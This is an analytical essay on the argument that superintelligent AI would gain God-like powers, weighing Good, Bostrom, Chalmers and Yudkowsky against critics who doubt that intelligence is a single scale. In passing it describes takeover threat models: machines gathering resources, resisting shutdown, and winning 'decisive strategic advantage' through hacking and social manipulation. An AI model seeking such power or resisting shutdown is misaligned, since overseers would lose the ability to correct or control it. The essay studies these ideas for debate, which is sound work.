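# Unlimited general intelligence and the argument that AI would gain God-like powers

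## What the argument claims, premise by premise

The argument from unlimited general intelligence is one of several arguments that artificial intelligence (AI) could be catastrophic for humanity. It begins with the observation that people dominate other animals because of their brains, not their muscles or teeth. The next premise is that a machine could have far more of the same kind of brainpower. The conclusion is that people would then be as helpless against it as other animals are against people. The British mathematician I. J. Good published the core of this reasoning in 1965. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its best-known form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and AI laboratory founders and investors have publicly repeated versions of it.

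Some critics doubt that machine ability can rise as fast or as far as the argument requires, and others doubt that good thinking leads to power so easily. A third objection is that the argument seems to rely on intelligence being a single quantity, like height or weight, when it may be a loose collection of abilities with no common measure.

*General intelligence*, in this debate, is the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. That definition leaves open whether the ability is one capacity or many. The argument takes a side in its first premise:

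1. General intelligence is a single capacity, and a mind can have more or less of it.
2. One artificial system can have this capacity. Such a system would be a *general-purpose optimiser*: a single system that searches for effective actions toward a goal in any domain.
3. People, or the machine itself, can amplify the capacity without limit, chiefly by adding speed and quantity.
4. More of the capacity means better performance at every task.
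5. Performance at that level brings *dominance*, which is power over outcomes that no other actor or coalition can check.

To *amplify* a system is to raise its ability by making it faster, copying it, giving it more computing power or improving its design. Premise 3 relies mostly on speed and copies because they seem to need only more hardware, not new ideas.

The five premises are meant to show that AI would gain God-like powers, but not that it would cause harm. To argue for harm, supporters add claims about the machine's goals. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review the two usual ones: a highly intelligent machine could have almost any final goal, and a few subgoals, such as gathering resources and resisting shutdown, help with a wide variety of final goals. Someone can accept all five premises and still expect a good outcome if they think the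 machine's goals will be good.

### Which premises the one-dimensionality objection attacks

The objection that intelligence has more than one dimension challenges premises 1 and 4. Anyone who accepts premise 1 must also accept the *single-scale view*, that all minds can be placed, at least roughly, on one line from less to more intelligent. The technology writer Kevin Kelly put this view first among the assumptions he thought unfounded.

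The *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), a popular introduction to Bostrom's ideas, gives a worked example of such a line. It puts rats at 10, chimpanzees at 30, a "village idiot" at 60, the average person at 100 and Einstein at 200, warns that real IQ does not work this way, and supposes that computers gain two points a year. Computers then need fifty years to get from the average person to Einstein. If the average person is instead at 98 and Einstein at 100, as in the FAQ's second version, they need only one year. The order of the minds is the same in both versions, so the difference in the forecast comes from the distances between them. The FAQ defends the second spacing by pointing out how little time evolution needed to get from chimpanzees to people, which is a reason to prefer that spacing but does not measure the distances.

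If there is no such line, "more of the capacity" has no definite meaning and premise 4 loses its support, though it could still be true for another reason. If a machine scores 9 in mathematics and 7 in negotiation, while a person scores 6 and 5, the machine is *better on every task*, meaning at least as good at each task and strictly better at one. Economists call this Pareto dominance, and it needs no common scale for mathematics and negotiation. If the machine scored only 4 in negotiation, it would have *uneven ability* (many AI researchers say "jaggedness"), far above people on some tasks and below them on others. Nobody could then rank the machine and the person without first deciding how much mathematics counts relative to negotiation. The objection therefore removes one reason to expect machines to surpass people at everything, namely that a gain in one ability must be a gain in all,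 but it does not show that they won't.

The other three premises can be kept with some rewording. A system could use a hundred unrelated skills to search for effective actions in every domain, which is enough for premise 2. Engineers can add speed and copies to a bundle of abilities as easily as to a single one, although the abilities may then grow at different rates. Premise 5 is about what performance lets a system achieve. It has its own critics, who argue over the *returns to intelligence*, meaning how much more a system achieves for each further gain in cognitive ability.

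Premise 3 also has critics who do not dispute premise 1. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) expresses some sympathy for doubts about the concept of general intelligence, but he grants the concept for the sake of argument and objects only to the assumed rate of growth. Even a complete answer to the one-dimensionality objection would therefore not answer his.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

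The argument usually starts from a paragraph in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever." Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Later quotations often omit that condition.

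Good's paper already contains both of the methods in premise 3. He expected computers to gain about a millionfold advantage over the brain in pulse speed. He also noted that the brain does vastly more things at once than any computer of his day, and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel". He thought it fairly probable that a machine of ordinary human intellect could be turned into an ultraintelligent one at double the cost, a surprisingly low figure that he did not derive. He half-jokingly valued the ultraintelligent machine at a "megakeynes", a million times what another writer had estimated the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth to the world (at least £100,000 million), and added that the value could be positive or negative. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the year 2000.

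Readers disagree about whether Good needed premise 1. Thorstad finds Good's claim most natural if there is an unambiguous concept of general intelligence that applies to machines. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) restates the definition domain by domain, so that the machine's intelligence must far surpass every human's in every intellectual domain. The second reading is closer to Good's words, since "all the intellectual activities" is a list and does not have to be a scale. The explosion uses only one activity on that list, designing machines. A system that surpassed people at that alone could start the explosion, but only its skill at designing machines would be certain to grow. Premises 1 and 4 were supposed to settle whether skill at diplomacy or biology would grow along with it.

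### Bostrom's definition and his three forms

Bostrom's definition is also a list, but a less demanding one. His short essay *Superintelligence* (2009) used "intelligence" for a whole "panoply of cognitive capacities", including creativity, social intuition and wisdom, and described superintelligence as outperforming the best human brains in every significant cognitive domain. His 2014 book of the same title is less strict, defining a superintelligence as an intellect which "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest." *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) illustrates this definition with a diagram of twenty domains. The superintelligence beats people in seventeen of them, while a "savant", a system like a pocket calculator or a protein-folding program, beats them in two. A machine can therefore be superintelligent in Bostrom's sense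 without being better than people at every task, and the definition by itself is weaker than premise 4.

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, whose definitions *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes from the book:

- *Speed superintelligence* does all that a human intellect can do, only much faster. Example: an artificial Einstein running at two hundred times normal speed, who makes a breakthrough every nine days or so where the original needed five years.
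- *Collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, vastly outstrips that of any existing cognitive system. Example: ten million copies of one good engineer, dividing up a project as a company does.
- *Quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". Example: a mind that sees things no person would see given any amount of time, as people grasp proofs that a chimpanzee never will.

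These forms are hard to place on a single scale. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes on the chapter for an online reading group, explains that each form is good at different tasks, or has a different "direct reach". A collective does well on work that splits into parallel parts, but gains less where each step must wait for the one before. Bostrom argues that all three forms have the same "indirect reach" because each could eventually bring about the other two. This replaces premise 1 with the claim that intelligence counts as one thing because each form can produce the others. That claim holds only if each form is good enough at AI research to do so, and it doesn't specify the resources or time required.

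The notes also show why premise 3 is mostly about speed and quantity. Bostrom could quantify the hardware advantage, with components about ten million times faster than neurons and signals that travel between them about two million times faster than between neurons. There is no such figure for quality, and according to the notes, it is not obvious how one would multiply quality by anything.

*Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) breaks Bostrom's case into numbered propositions and objects that he never offers a definition of intelligence "amenable to quantification". *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* makes the book's inadequate account of intelligence its main criticism. The objection is fair, but it matters more for some claims than others. We need a unit of intelligence to say that a machine's intelligence doubled, but we can say that it beats people in most domains just by comparing them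 within each domain.

### Where "God-like" comes from

Religious vocabulary has been part of the argument from the start. Good wrote that "probably Man will construct the deus ex machina in his own image", a pun on the god whom stage machinery lowered into Greek plays to resolve the plot.

Two later phrases made the comparison common. According to the *Superintelligence FAQ*, Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, described superintelligent AI as "something approaching absolute power" and as "the number one risk for this century". The FAQ attributes both remarks to interviews it doesn't identify, so its evidence for the first is second-hand. The second is better supported because the investor Ian Hogarth also quotes it and dates it to 2011.

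Hogarth supplied the phrase "God-like AI" in his *Financial Times* essay of April 2023, *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*. He argued that "AGI", for artificial general intelligence, failed to convey the enormity of the technology. He used "God-like AI" instead to mean a superintelligent computer that learns and develops on its own, understands its environment without supervision and can transform the world around it. He wrote that it could be "a force beyond our control or understanding". When members of the forum LessWrong discussed the essay, one called the term sensationalist and an easy target for critics, while another defended it as shorthand for the powers that people have traditionally ascribed to gods.

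Hogarth's description is almost entirely about premise 5. It attributes great power to the machine, but it doesn't cover whether intelligence is one capacity, and it doesn't require omnipotence. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report with Legg as its last author, explicitly denies that progress far beyond human level would make artificial superintelligence omnipotent, or guarantee that it could cure ageing or reshape matter at will.

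### Three strengths of "without limit"

Premise 3 changes a great deal with the meaning of "without limit". Taken literally, the phrase means that ability has no ceiling at all. An argument that Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a leading writer on AI risk, made in 1996 points that way, and Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, quotes it. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and that AI systems take over the research. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three. The total time is

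2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

and within those four years speed passes every finite value. The mathematics is sound if each doubling always costs the same amount of thinking. Even then, what becomes infinite is speed, which is why Hutter treats a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion as different events. He also separates an "intelligence singularity", infinite intelligence in finite time, from an "intelligence explosion", a rapid rise far beyond human level, and he expects the laws of physics to rule out a singularity in the strict sense. Bostrom's own growth model has the same runaway shape. In Thorstad's summary, intelligence in that model doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level at 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. That is a property of the equation, and Bostrom's conclusions do not rest on anything infinite.

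Most of the argument's defenders make a weaker claim, that machines can rise very far above people before reaching a limit. Examples include Good's phrase "left far behind" and Bostrom's position in the 2014 book that nobody knows how intelligent a mind can be but that artificial minds can greatly exceed biological ones. The philosopher David Chalmers speaks of a gap as large as that between a mouse and the cleverest human. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, whom Thorstad also cites, set their minimum at two to three orders of magnitude above human level, a figure that has a clear meaning only if intelligence has a zero point and a unit. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) answers the objection that nothing grows forever by arguing that the scale need not be infinite, because a machine vastly above human level would be dangerous enough.

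"Above human" also needs a comparison group, and authors choose different ones. Good's machine surpasses any individual. Genewein and colleagues require more capability than large organisations of people have. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) describe systems that far surpass humanity as a whole. For premise 5, this choice matters more than the number of orders of magnitude, because a machine that outthinks every individual may still lose to a government or an alliance.

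In the weakest version, an AI needs only enough ability to win. Bostrom's account of power takes this form. *Don't Fear the Reaper* reports that he uses "decisive strategic advantage" to mean a technological lead large enough for complete world domination. His "superpowers", which include hacking, strategy and social manipulation, are also relative. According to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 8*, an AI has one only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. This threshold is high but finite, and it applies to each skill separately. Bales and colleagues require even less. Their version needs systems with high ability only at tasks useful for gaining power, without any unified general intelligence, and large numbers of cooperating copies might suffice instead.

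## The case that a scaled-up general intelligence would dominate

Bostrom's threshold applies to each skill separately, so even the weakest version of the argument needs a reason to expect one machine to pass that threshold in several skills at once. Yudkowsky's reason is that people already have an ability that works in almost every field. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization".

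Yudkowsky uses *optimise* to mean steering the future toward outcomes that rank high in some order of preference. The chess computer Deep Blue could steer a game toward a win against Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, but it could only play chess. Bees likewise build only hives and beavers only dams, whereas a human engineer can study both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. Yudkowsky calls this kind of optimisation *cross-domain*. Natural selection also works across domains, but human engineers are more *efficient* because they are faster and need less computation.

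On this definition, a mind becomes more intelligent by hitting narrower targets, with less computing, in a wider range of domains. These are three separate quantities, and the definition gives no rule for weighing them against each other. It describes a general-purpose optimiser (premise 2) but doesn't establish that all such optimisers can be ranked on a single scale (premise 1). Yudkowsky puts little weight on the wording, writing that if a machine can build a shell around a star to collect its energy, it hardly matters whether anyone calls it intelligent.

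Yudkowsky's evidence that such an ability exists is human history. His essay *The Power of Intelligence*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes early humans as soft-fingered animals without claws, armour or venom, whose descendants left footprints on the Moon. In his words, "one trick cured smallpox and built airplanes and cultivated wheat and tamed fire." Our ancestors never dealt with vaccines or spacecraft, so natural selection cannot have equipped the brain specifically for either. Yudkowsky concludes that both came from a general power to find paths through chains of cause and effect. He grants that it sounds wrong to promise a trip to Mars, a cure for cancer and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis (a famous problem about prime numbers) from one source, but he attributes this to the difficulty of seeing how one process could have such varied powers.

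### What "more general" can mean

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, denies that general intelligence exists. He thinks human intelligence is specialised in the problem of being human, just as an octopus's is in being an octopus. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), also by Yudkowsky, answers with an example about predicting coin flips.

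Suppose that nobody knows how biased the coin is. One very narrow method always gives heads a probability of 0.73. A more general one, Laplace's rule of succession, learns from the flips so far. After M heads and N tails, it gives heads a probability of

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

Laplace's rule gives ½ before any flips and 5/6 after four heads and no tails. If the coin lands heads 73% of the time, the rule's prediction reaches about ¾ within a dozen flips and gets close to 73% after a couple of hundred. If the coin lands heads only 7% of the time, the rule adjusts to that too, while the narrow method goes on predicting 0.73 forever. A person is more general still, and would soon spot the pattern in heads, tails, tails, heads, tails, tails, whereas Laplace's rule would settle on a probability of one third for heads on every flip. Yudkowsky ranks Solomonoff induction above the person. It is a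 theoretical method that covers every pattern a computer program could generate and favours the simpler ones, though no real computer could carry it out.

The example gives "more general" a clear meaning without requiring a unit of intelligence. The narrow method beats Laplace's rule on the first few flips of the coin it suits best, so the example does not show that a more general mind is better on every task. Laplace's rule, the more general method, is nearly as good on that coin and far better elsewhere. This result is weaker than premise 4, although a machine could be dangerous without meeting that stricter standard.

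### Chalmers's three premises

A general ability could exist without machines ever having much more of it than people do. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out the case that they will. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for superintelligence. His argument has three premises:

1. *Equivalence*: there will be AI before long.
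2. *Extension*: if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. *Amplification*: if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Each premise holds only if there are no "defeaters", meaning anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Examples include a nuclear war or a decision not to build such systems.

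Chalmers gives two arguments for the equivalence premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster. He measures intelligence purely by behaviour, so he can set aside the question of whether the machine would be conscious.

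The extension premise depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method *extendible* if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Having babies is not extendible, since getting better at conceiving children does not make the children more intelligent. Simulating a brain isn't clearly extendible either, because a more accurate copy of a person is no cleverer than the person. Machine learning is a better candidate, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. It is also the method behind today's leading AI systems.

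Chalmers supports the amplification premise by turning Good's reasoning into a proof by induction. If people can build a machine somewhat more intelligent than themselves, that machine can build one more intelligent than itself by a similar margin, and so on. The proof depends on what he calls the *proportionality thesis*, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

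A small change to this thesis greatly changes the result. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the people who started the process. If the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the total improvement never exceeds about 21%. Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. He still finds the thesis plausible, because small differences in ability between people seem to make large differences to what they design. For example, Alan Turing designed a computer, while an average person designs nothing of importance. But this example covers only one step, between human designers, and doesn't show whether the next step would be harder.

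The thesis also needs a scale of intelligence, since it compares proportions. Chalmers admits that if the argument works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some other measure that ranks all minds in the same order. On a logarithmic scale, for instance, constant percentage gains become equal steps, so each step is a smaller proportion of the total than the one before. He therefore restricts the argument to measures that match people's intuitive sense of how far apart minds are. The *Superintelligence FAQ* relies on a similar judgement in deciding how far apart to place the average person and Einstein.

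### An intelligence explosion without a single intelligence

Chalmers also offers a version of the argument for people who doubt that intelligence is one thing. It replaces intelligence with two more specific capacities, G and H. G must be *self-amplifying*, meaning that systems with more of it are proportionately better at creating systems with G. H is some capacity that people care about, and it must rise when G rises far enough. For example, G might be programming ability and H some kind of reasoning.

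The mathematics is short. Let G(x) be the amount of G that a system x has, and let G′(x) be the largest amount that x could build into another system. Chalmers assumes that whenever system a has more G than system b,

G′(a) / G′(b) ≥ G(a) / G(b).

Suppose people can build a machine with δ times their own level of G, where δ > 1. By the assumption, that machine's building ability is at least δ times theirs, so it can build a machine with δ² times the human level. The nth machine can have δⁿ times the human level, which eventually exceeds any number. H then also grows without limit, provided that for every level of H, some level of G guarantees it.

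The condition on H is easy to meet, but it guarantees little about how fast H grows. In one of Chalmers's examples, a hundredfold rise in H takes a thousandfold rise in G. If G grows 10% each generation, that takes 73 generations, compared with 49 for a hundredfold rise in G. If H grew only with the logarithm of G, it would still pass every level eventually, but it would gain a fixed amount each generation while G grew exponentially.

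Chalmers's argument needs the link between G and H to hold only for some type of system that people can build, not for all possible minds. A system with a lot of G also does not need H itself if it can create other systems that have H. Chalmers gives the example of a good designer who may not be happy but could perhaps create systems that are. Similarly, a machine that programs brilliantly but negotiates badly might write a program that negotiates well.

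Instead of premise 1, this version assumes that some capacity can amplify itself and that particular other capacities rise with it. Chalmers says it is an open question how strongly these capacities are correlated, and warns that abilities which go together in people may not go together in machines. He suspects that enough of them will, but he doesn't show that these include skill at war or at gaining control of the world. He thinks a lack of motivation is the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion, because people, or the machines themselves, may choose not to build the next generation.

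### What hardware offers that brains do not

Chalmers does not specify how the machines would improve. Bostrom's 2014 book lists ten advantages that digital minds could have over biological ones. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces the full list, and the table gives the advantages easiest to compare.

| Feature | Human brain | Digital system | What Bostrom infers |
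|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of parts | Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second (200 Hz) | Processors run at about 2 billion cycles a second (2 GHz) | A machine can work through long chains of steps that a brain has no time for |
| Signal speed | At most 120 metres a second | 300 million metres a second, using light | Distant parts of a machine can work closely together |
| Largest size at which a signal can cross and return within 10 milliseconds | About 0.11 cubic metres | About 6.1 × 10¹⁷ cubic metres, the size of a dwarf planet | A single mind could be enormously larger than a brain |
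| Number of parts | Somewhat under 100 billion neurons | Grows with the hardware, up to very high physical limits | Neither a skull nor a food supply limits growth |
| Working memory | Four or five items at once | Can be much larger | A machine might grasp at once what people must work out slowly |
| Long-term memory | About 1 billion bits, on one estimate | A cheap smartphone holds roughly a hundred times as much | A machine can store more and find it faster |
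| Copying | A baby knows nothing that its parents learned | A copied program keeps all its skills | Skilled workers can multiply as fast as hardware allows |

Bostrom adds that digital minds don't tire after a few hours or decay after a few decades. Programmers can experiment on software far more easily than surgeons can on a brain, and they can add specialised modules. People see effortlessly because much of the brain is dedicated to vision, and an artificial mind might have equally good modules for engineering or business strategy.

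The ten-million-fold gap between 200 Hz and 2 GHz is a gap in component speed. The gap in thinking speed may be smaller, because a processor may need many cycles to do the work of one firing neuron. If Anyone Builds It's *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a companion page to a 2025 book that Yudkowsky co-wrote, allows for this by assuming that each firing takes a thousand sequential transistor operations, and still gets a machine that thinks 10,000 times faster than a person. It puts the fastest neurons at 100 Hz and offers the result as an illustration of what physics allows, rather than a forecast. The calculation also assumes that someone has found the right algorithm to run.

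Yudkowsky thinks algorithms matter more than speed. In his 2013 paper, he observes that humans are the dominant species on Earth but don't have the fastest neurons. They don't have the largest brains either, since by Bostrom's figures a sperm whale's is five times the size of a human's. The hardware comparison shows how much room for growth a machine would have, but claims about the quality of its thinking need a separate argument.

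### From chimpanzees to people

On the quality of intelligence, defenders compare humans with chimpanzees. Human brains are about three times the size of those of living great apes, according to Scientific American's *What Makes the Human Brain Special*. For chimpanzees specifically, Bostrom puts the ratio at three and a half and Yudkowsky at four. Yudkowsky adds that humans and chimpanzees share 95% of their genetic material. Chimpanzees are perhaps five times stronger than people, according to Harvard Magazine (2023). Yet people have built nuclear weapons and walked on the Moon, while chimpanzees have not come close to doing either.

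Bostrom concludes that small changes in the size and wiring of a brain can have huge consequences. Machines could differ from people in both respects by far more than people differ from chimpanzees, so he thinks the consequences would probably be "even more profound."

Chollet replies that if brainpower were decisive, people with exceptionally high IQs would already be taking over the world and solving its great problems. Yudkowsky answers that the range of human ability is too narrow to test the claim, since Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster than other people's. Someone who studied only chimpanzees and saw that even the cleverest built no rockets would be wrong to conclude that no primate could.

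Yudkowsky also argues from the growth of the human brain, which uses about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation let the brain do the same thinking with 19%, and further thinking were of little use, natural selection would favour a smaller brain and use the saved energy elsewhere, perhaps on the immune system. Instead, human ancestors' brains grew larger while, he argues, their algorithms were improving. He compares this to the Jevons paradox, in which more efficient lighting leads people to spend more on lighting in total because each unit of spending buys more light. He concludes that better algorithms made extra brain tissue more valuable, and that improvements in thinking remained useful for most of human evolution.

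The payoff in that argument is surviving descendants, not power over the world. Yudkowsky notes that John von Neumann, often called the cleverest person of his time, had one child. He also accepts that the evidence shows the direction of the effect but not its size, and that selection for larger brains cannot have been strong recently, since Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern people.

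Researchers disagree about whether the ability that grew was general. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Rethinking What Makes Human Intelligence Unique*, Jessica Cantlon attributes human intelligence to greater general capacity rather than one or two special skills. She thinks that people differ from other primates in degree, and that these differences in degree lead to differences in kind in cognition. An experiment by Herrmann and colleagues, summarised in *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, suggests otherwise. Children aged two and a half did about as well as chimpanzees on tasks involving physical objects, and much better on social tasks. Herrmann and colleagues saw no support for general intelligence in these results. But the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children had most of their mental development ahead of them. The experiment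 is therefore stronger evidence that human social skills appear early than that these skills explain the whole difference between adult humans and adult chimpanzees.

### The objection from culture

If social skills come first, people may owe their power mainly to learning from one another. Chollet takes this view in the essay that MIRI quotes, where he writes, "A smart human raised in the jungle is but a hairless ape." He says someone of great potential born 10,000 years ago would have known one language of fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. He concludes that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, tools and institutions, and that a superhuman brain placed in a human body today would probably achieve no more than a clever person does.

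The anthropologist Joseph Henrich is the best-known proponent of the underlying theory. *Small steps for mankind* summarises his view that people owe their exceptional abilities to culture accumulated over many generations. Culture has even changed the human body. Henrich told Harvard Magazine that people have small stomachs and short colons because cooking does part of the digestion, and that they can be weak because they have tools. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* extends the idea to inventions, which need a particular inventor "no more than our thoughts require a specific neuron."

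If this is right, the chimpanzee comparison attributes to better brains what culture achieved. Yudkowsky himself illustrates the problem in a 2013 paper by comparing human success to the return on an investment portfolio. The more of it came from language, writing and large populations, the less can have come from better brains, just as a larger share from stocks leaves a smaller share from bonds. A species may also gain the ability to pass on knowledge only once. Going from passing on nothing to passing on 1% of what each generation learns might matter far more than going from 1% to 99%. In that case, we could not expect a machine with a better brain than ours to repeat the jump from chimpanzee to human.

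Experiments suggest that brains and culture both matter. Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, had people and simple computer programs invent virtual objects. Human reasoning contributed a lot, but groups made more complex objects than any isolated person could in the same time. Miu and Morgan (2020), in *Cultural adaptation is maximised when intelligent individuals rarely think for themselves*, simulated populations. On hard tasks, the most successful populations consisted of highly intelligent individuals who seldom invented anything and mostly recombined what others already knew. These results are evidence against Chollet's claim that brains are not the bottleneck, and equally against treating the Moon landing as the achievement of a single kind of brain.

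### The reply that machines can share culture faster

Defenders can accept much of this and answer that machines would be better at culture too. Sotala, in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, counts copying, perfect cooperation and the direct transfer of skills among the advantages of digital minds. Bostrom imagines a billion copies of one program that pool their memories every hour, so that each knows everything the others have just learned. People need years of teaching to pass on what they know to a single student. The copies could also share one goal and so avoid the conflicts of interest that hamper human groups. Bostrom notes that pooling memories would require the copies to store them in a common format, which the first simulated human brains would not do.

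Even if culture is a one-time gain, Yudkowsky doubts that people have already received most of it. They cannot copy a skill from one head to another, and he thinks they may be closer to 1% past the threshold than 99%. He also asks why the printing press had such large effects if speech and writing had already delivered most of the benefit. But he concedes that historical growth figures can hardly confirm or refute a claim about one-time gains.

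Yudkowsky's example of how badly human minds combine is a 1999 chess game between Kasparov and a team that anyone could join over the internet. More than 50,000 people took part, about 5,000 voted on a typical move, and young chess stars advised them. The team played far better than its individual members could have, but Kasparov won after four months. Yudkowsky attributes the loss to how little people can convey through speech, since no player could copy a careful analysis into a hundred other minds. He later added that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussion, which makes the result weaker evidence.

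Yudkowsky's stronger example is the Go program AlphaGo Zero. People have built up knowledge of Go over many generations, and no one could rediscover it alone. AlphaGo Zero started with none of it, played against itself for three days and surpassed all human players. Yudkowsky sees no reason why a more general system could not do the same with scientific reasoning. But Go has fixed rules, and a program can play millions of games without interacting with the outside world, whereas a scientist has to test a drug to find out whether it works.

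Research on culture also suggests that faster sharing isn't always better. Derex and Boyd's groups produced the most complex objects when information was easy to get but the population was only partly connected. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* lists variety, social contact and accurate copying among the drivers of innovation. A billion identical programs that merged their memories every hour would have plenty of contact and accuracy but might have little variety. Their designers could keep groups of copies apart for a time so that the groups developed different ideas, but sharing would then lose some of the speed that made it an advantage.

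## The case that the argument assumes a single scale

Good, Bostrom, Chalmers and Yudkowsky all write about machines with more intelligence than people. Critics answer that the word "more" already takes a disputed view for granted. Their objection has four steps:

1. To call one mind more intelligent than another, we need an order in which to place them.
2. Ability differs from task to task, so one mind can be ahead on some tasks and behind on others.
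3. To rank two such minds, we have to decide how much each task counts, and every choice of weights is arbitrary.
4. "More intelligent" therefore has no definite meaning for such minds, and neither does "amplify intelligence without limit".

Suppose that system A scores 9 in mathematics and 3 in negotiation, while system B scores 5 and 6. If the two tasks count equally, A averages 6 and B averages 5.5, so A is more intelligent. If mathematics counts for one third and negotiation for two thirds, A averages 5 and B averages 5.67, so B is more intelligent. B ranks higher whenever the weight on mathematics is below three sevenths, or about 43%.

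Even with equal weights, the ranking depends on the units. If examiners doubled all the marks for negotiation, A would average 7.5 and B 8.5, so B would now win although neither system had changed.

Amplification has the same problem. Suppose engineers raise A's mathematics score from 9 to 18 and leave its negotiation score at 3. Its average rises from 6 to 10.5, but someone who judges a mind by its weakest ability would still give it a 3, however high its mathematics score went.

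A system that scored 9 and 7 would still beat both A and B under any weights, because it is better on every task in the sense defined earlier. The objection matters only when each of two minds is better than the other at some task, as is true of A and B and sometimes of real AI models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which gives each model a single capability score, acknowledges that one model may lead another in coding and trail it in tasks that involve images. Even so, it finds that the single score predicts most test results well.

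### The missing ladder

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) call the single-scale view the "linear model" of intelligence. According to a summary on Schwitzgebel's blog, most people would rank animals by intelligence from nematodes (tiny worms) up through frogs, cats and apes to humans.

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on his blog, The Technium, Kevin Kelly asks how we would rank the intelligence of eight animals, including a parrot, an octopus, a squirrel and a gorilla. He says there is no scientific evidence of a correct order. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person can do, but nobody concludes that squirrels are smarter than people.

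The two lists are compatible. The animals on the first differ so much in ability that most ways of weighting their abilities would rank them in the same order, while those on Kelly's list have different specialities, like A and B.

Kelly names five assumptions behind the fear that a superhuman AI will soon take over:

- AI is already getting smarter than us at an exponential rate.
- AI will become a general-purpose intelligence like our own.
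- Engineers can reproduce human intelligence in silicon.
- Intelligence can expand without limit.
- A superintelligence could solve most of our problems.

Kelly thinks that picturing intelligence as a ladder makes it easier to believe the fourth assumption, that intelligence can grow without limit. People who think of intelligence as something like loudness can easily imagine turning it up forever. Kelly replies that every physical quantity we know of is finite, and asks why humans could not already be at the maximum. His point about finite quantities does little to weaken the argument, because most versions require only that the limit be far above the human level.

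Kelly's essay makes a better point about self-improvement. He lists possible minds, including one that can imagine a greater mind but cannot build it, and another that can build a greater mind but go no further. Such minds are easy to imagine if intelligence is many abilities, but puzzling if it is a single capacity, since a smarter mind should then also be better at designing minds. Either kind would break Good's chain of machines that design better machines. But Kelly gives no reason to think that these minds are more likely than ones that could continue the chain. He also grants that he could be wrong and that someone might discover a universal measure of intelligence.

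Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, reaches a similar conclusion from the history of AI in *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* (2017). He argues that people who expect machines to overtake us imagine AI gradually advancing along a line "rather like IQ", on which each species has a place. He prefers a picture from the philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman, in which intelligence is a space with many dimensions and AI moves through it in many directions at once.

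As evidence, Bundy cites four famous systems, none of which could do what the others did. Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess, Boss won a contest for self-driving cars in 2007, Watson won the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011, and AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Bundy worries that people who see a machine win at Go will assume it is clever in other ways, as a human champion might be, and will trust it with tasks it cannot do.

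These examples are now out of date, since a single language model can write software, prove theorems and answer questions about medicine or law. Bundy expected a "zoo" of specialised machines, but developers have put much of their effort into general-purpose ones. He also predicted that the areas in which AI is incompetent would shrink but not disappear. Progress so far is consistent with that, though it doesn't show that any of these areas will remain.

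### Whether every gain has a cost

Kelly and the neuroscientist Erik Hoel go further and argue that a mind cannot be excellent at everything. Kelly compares a general-purpose mind to a Swiss Army knife, which does many jobs but none very well. He thinks engineers can never maximize every quality at once, and that the same limit applies to minds.

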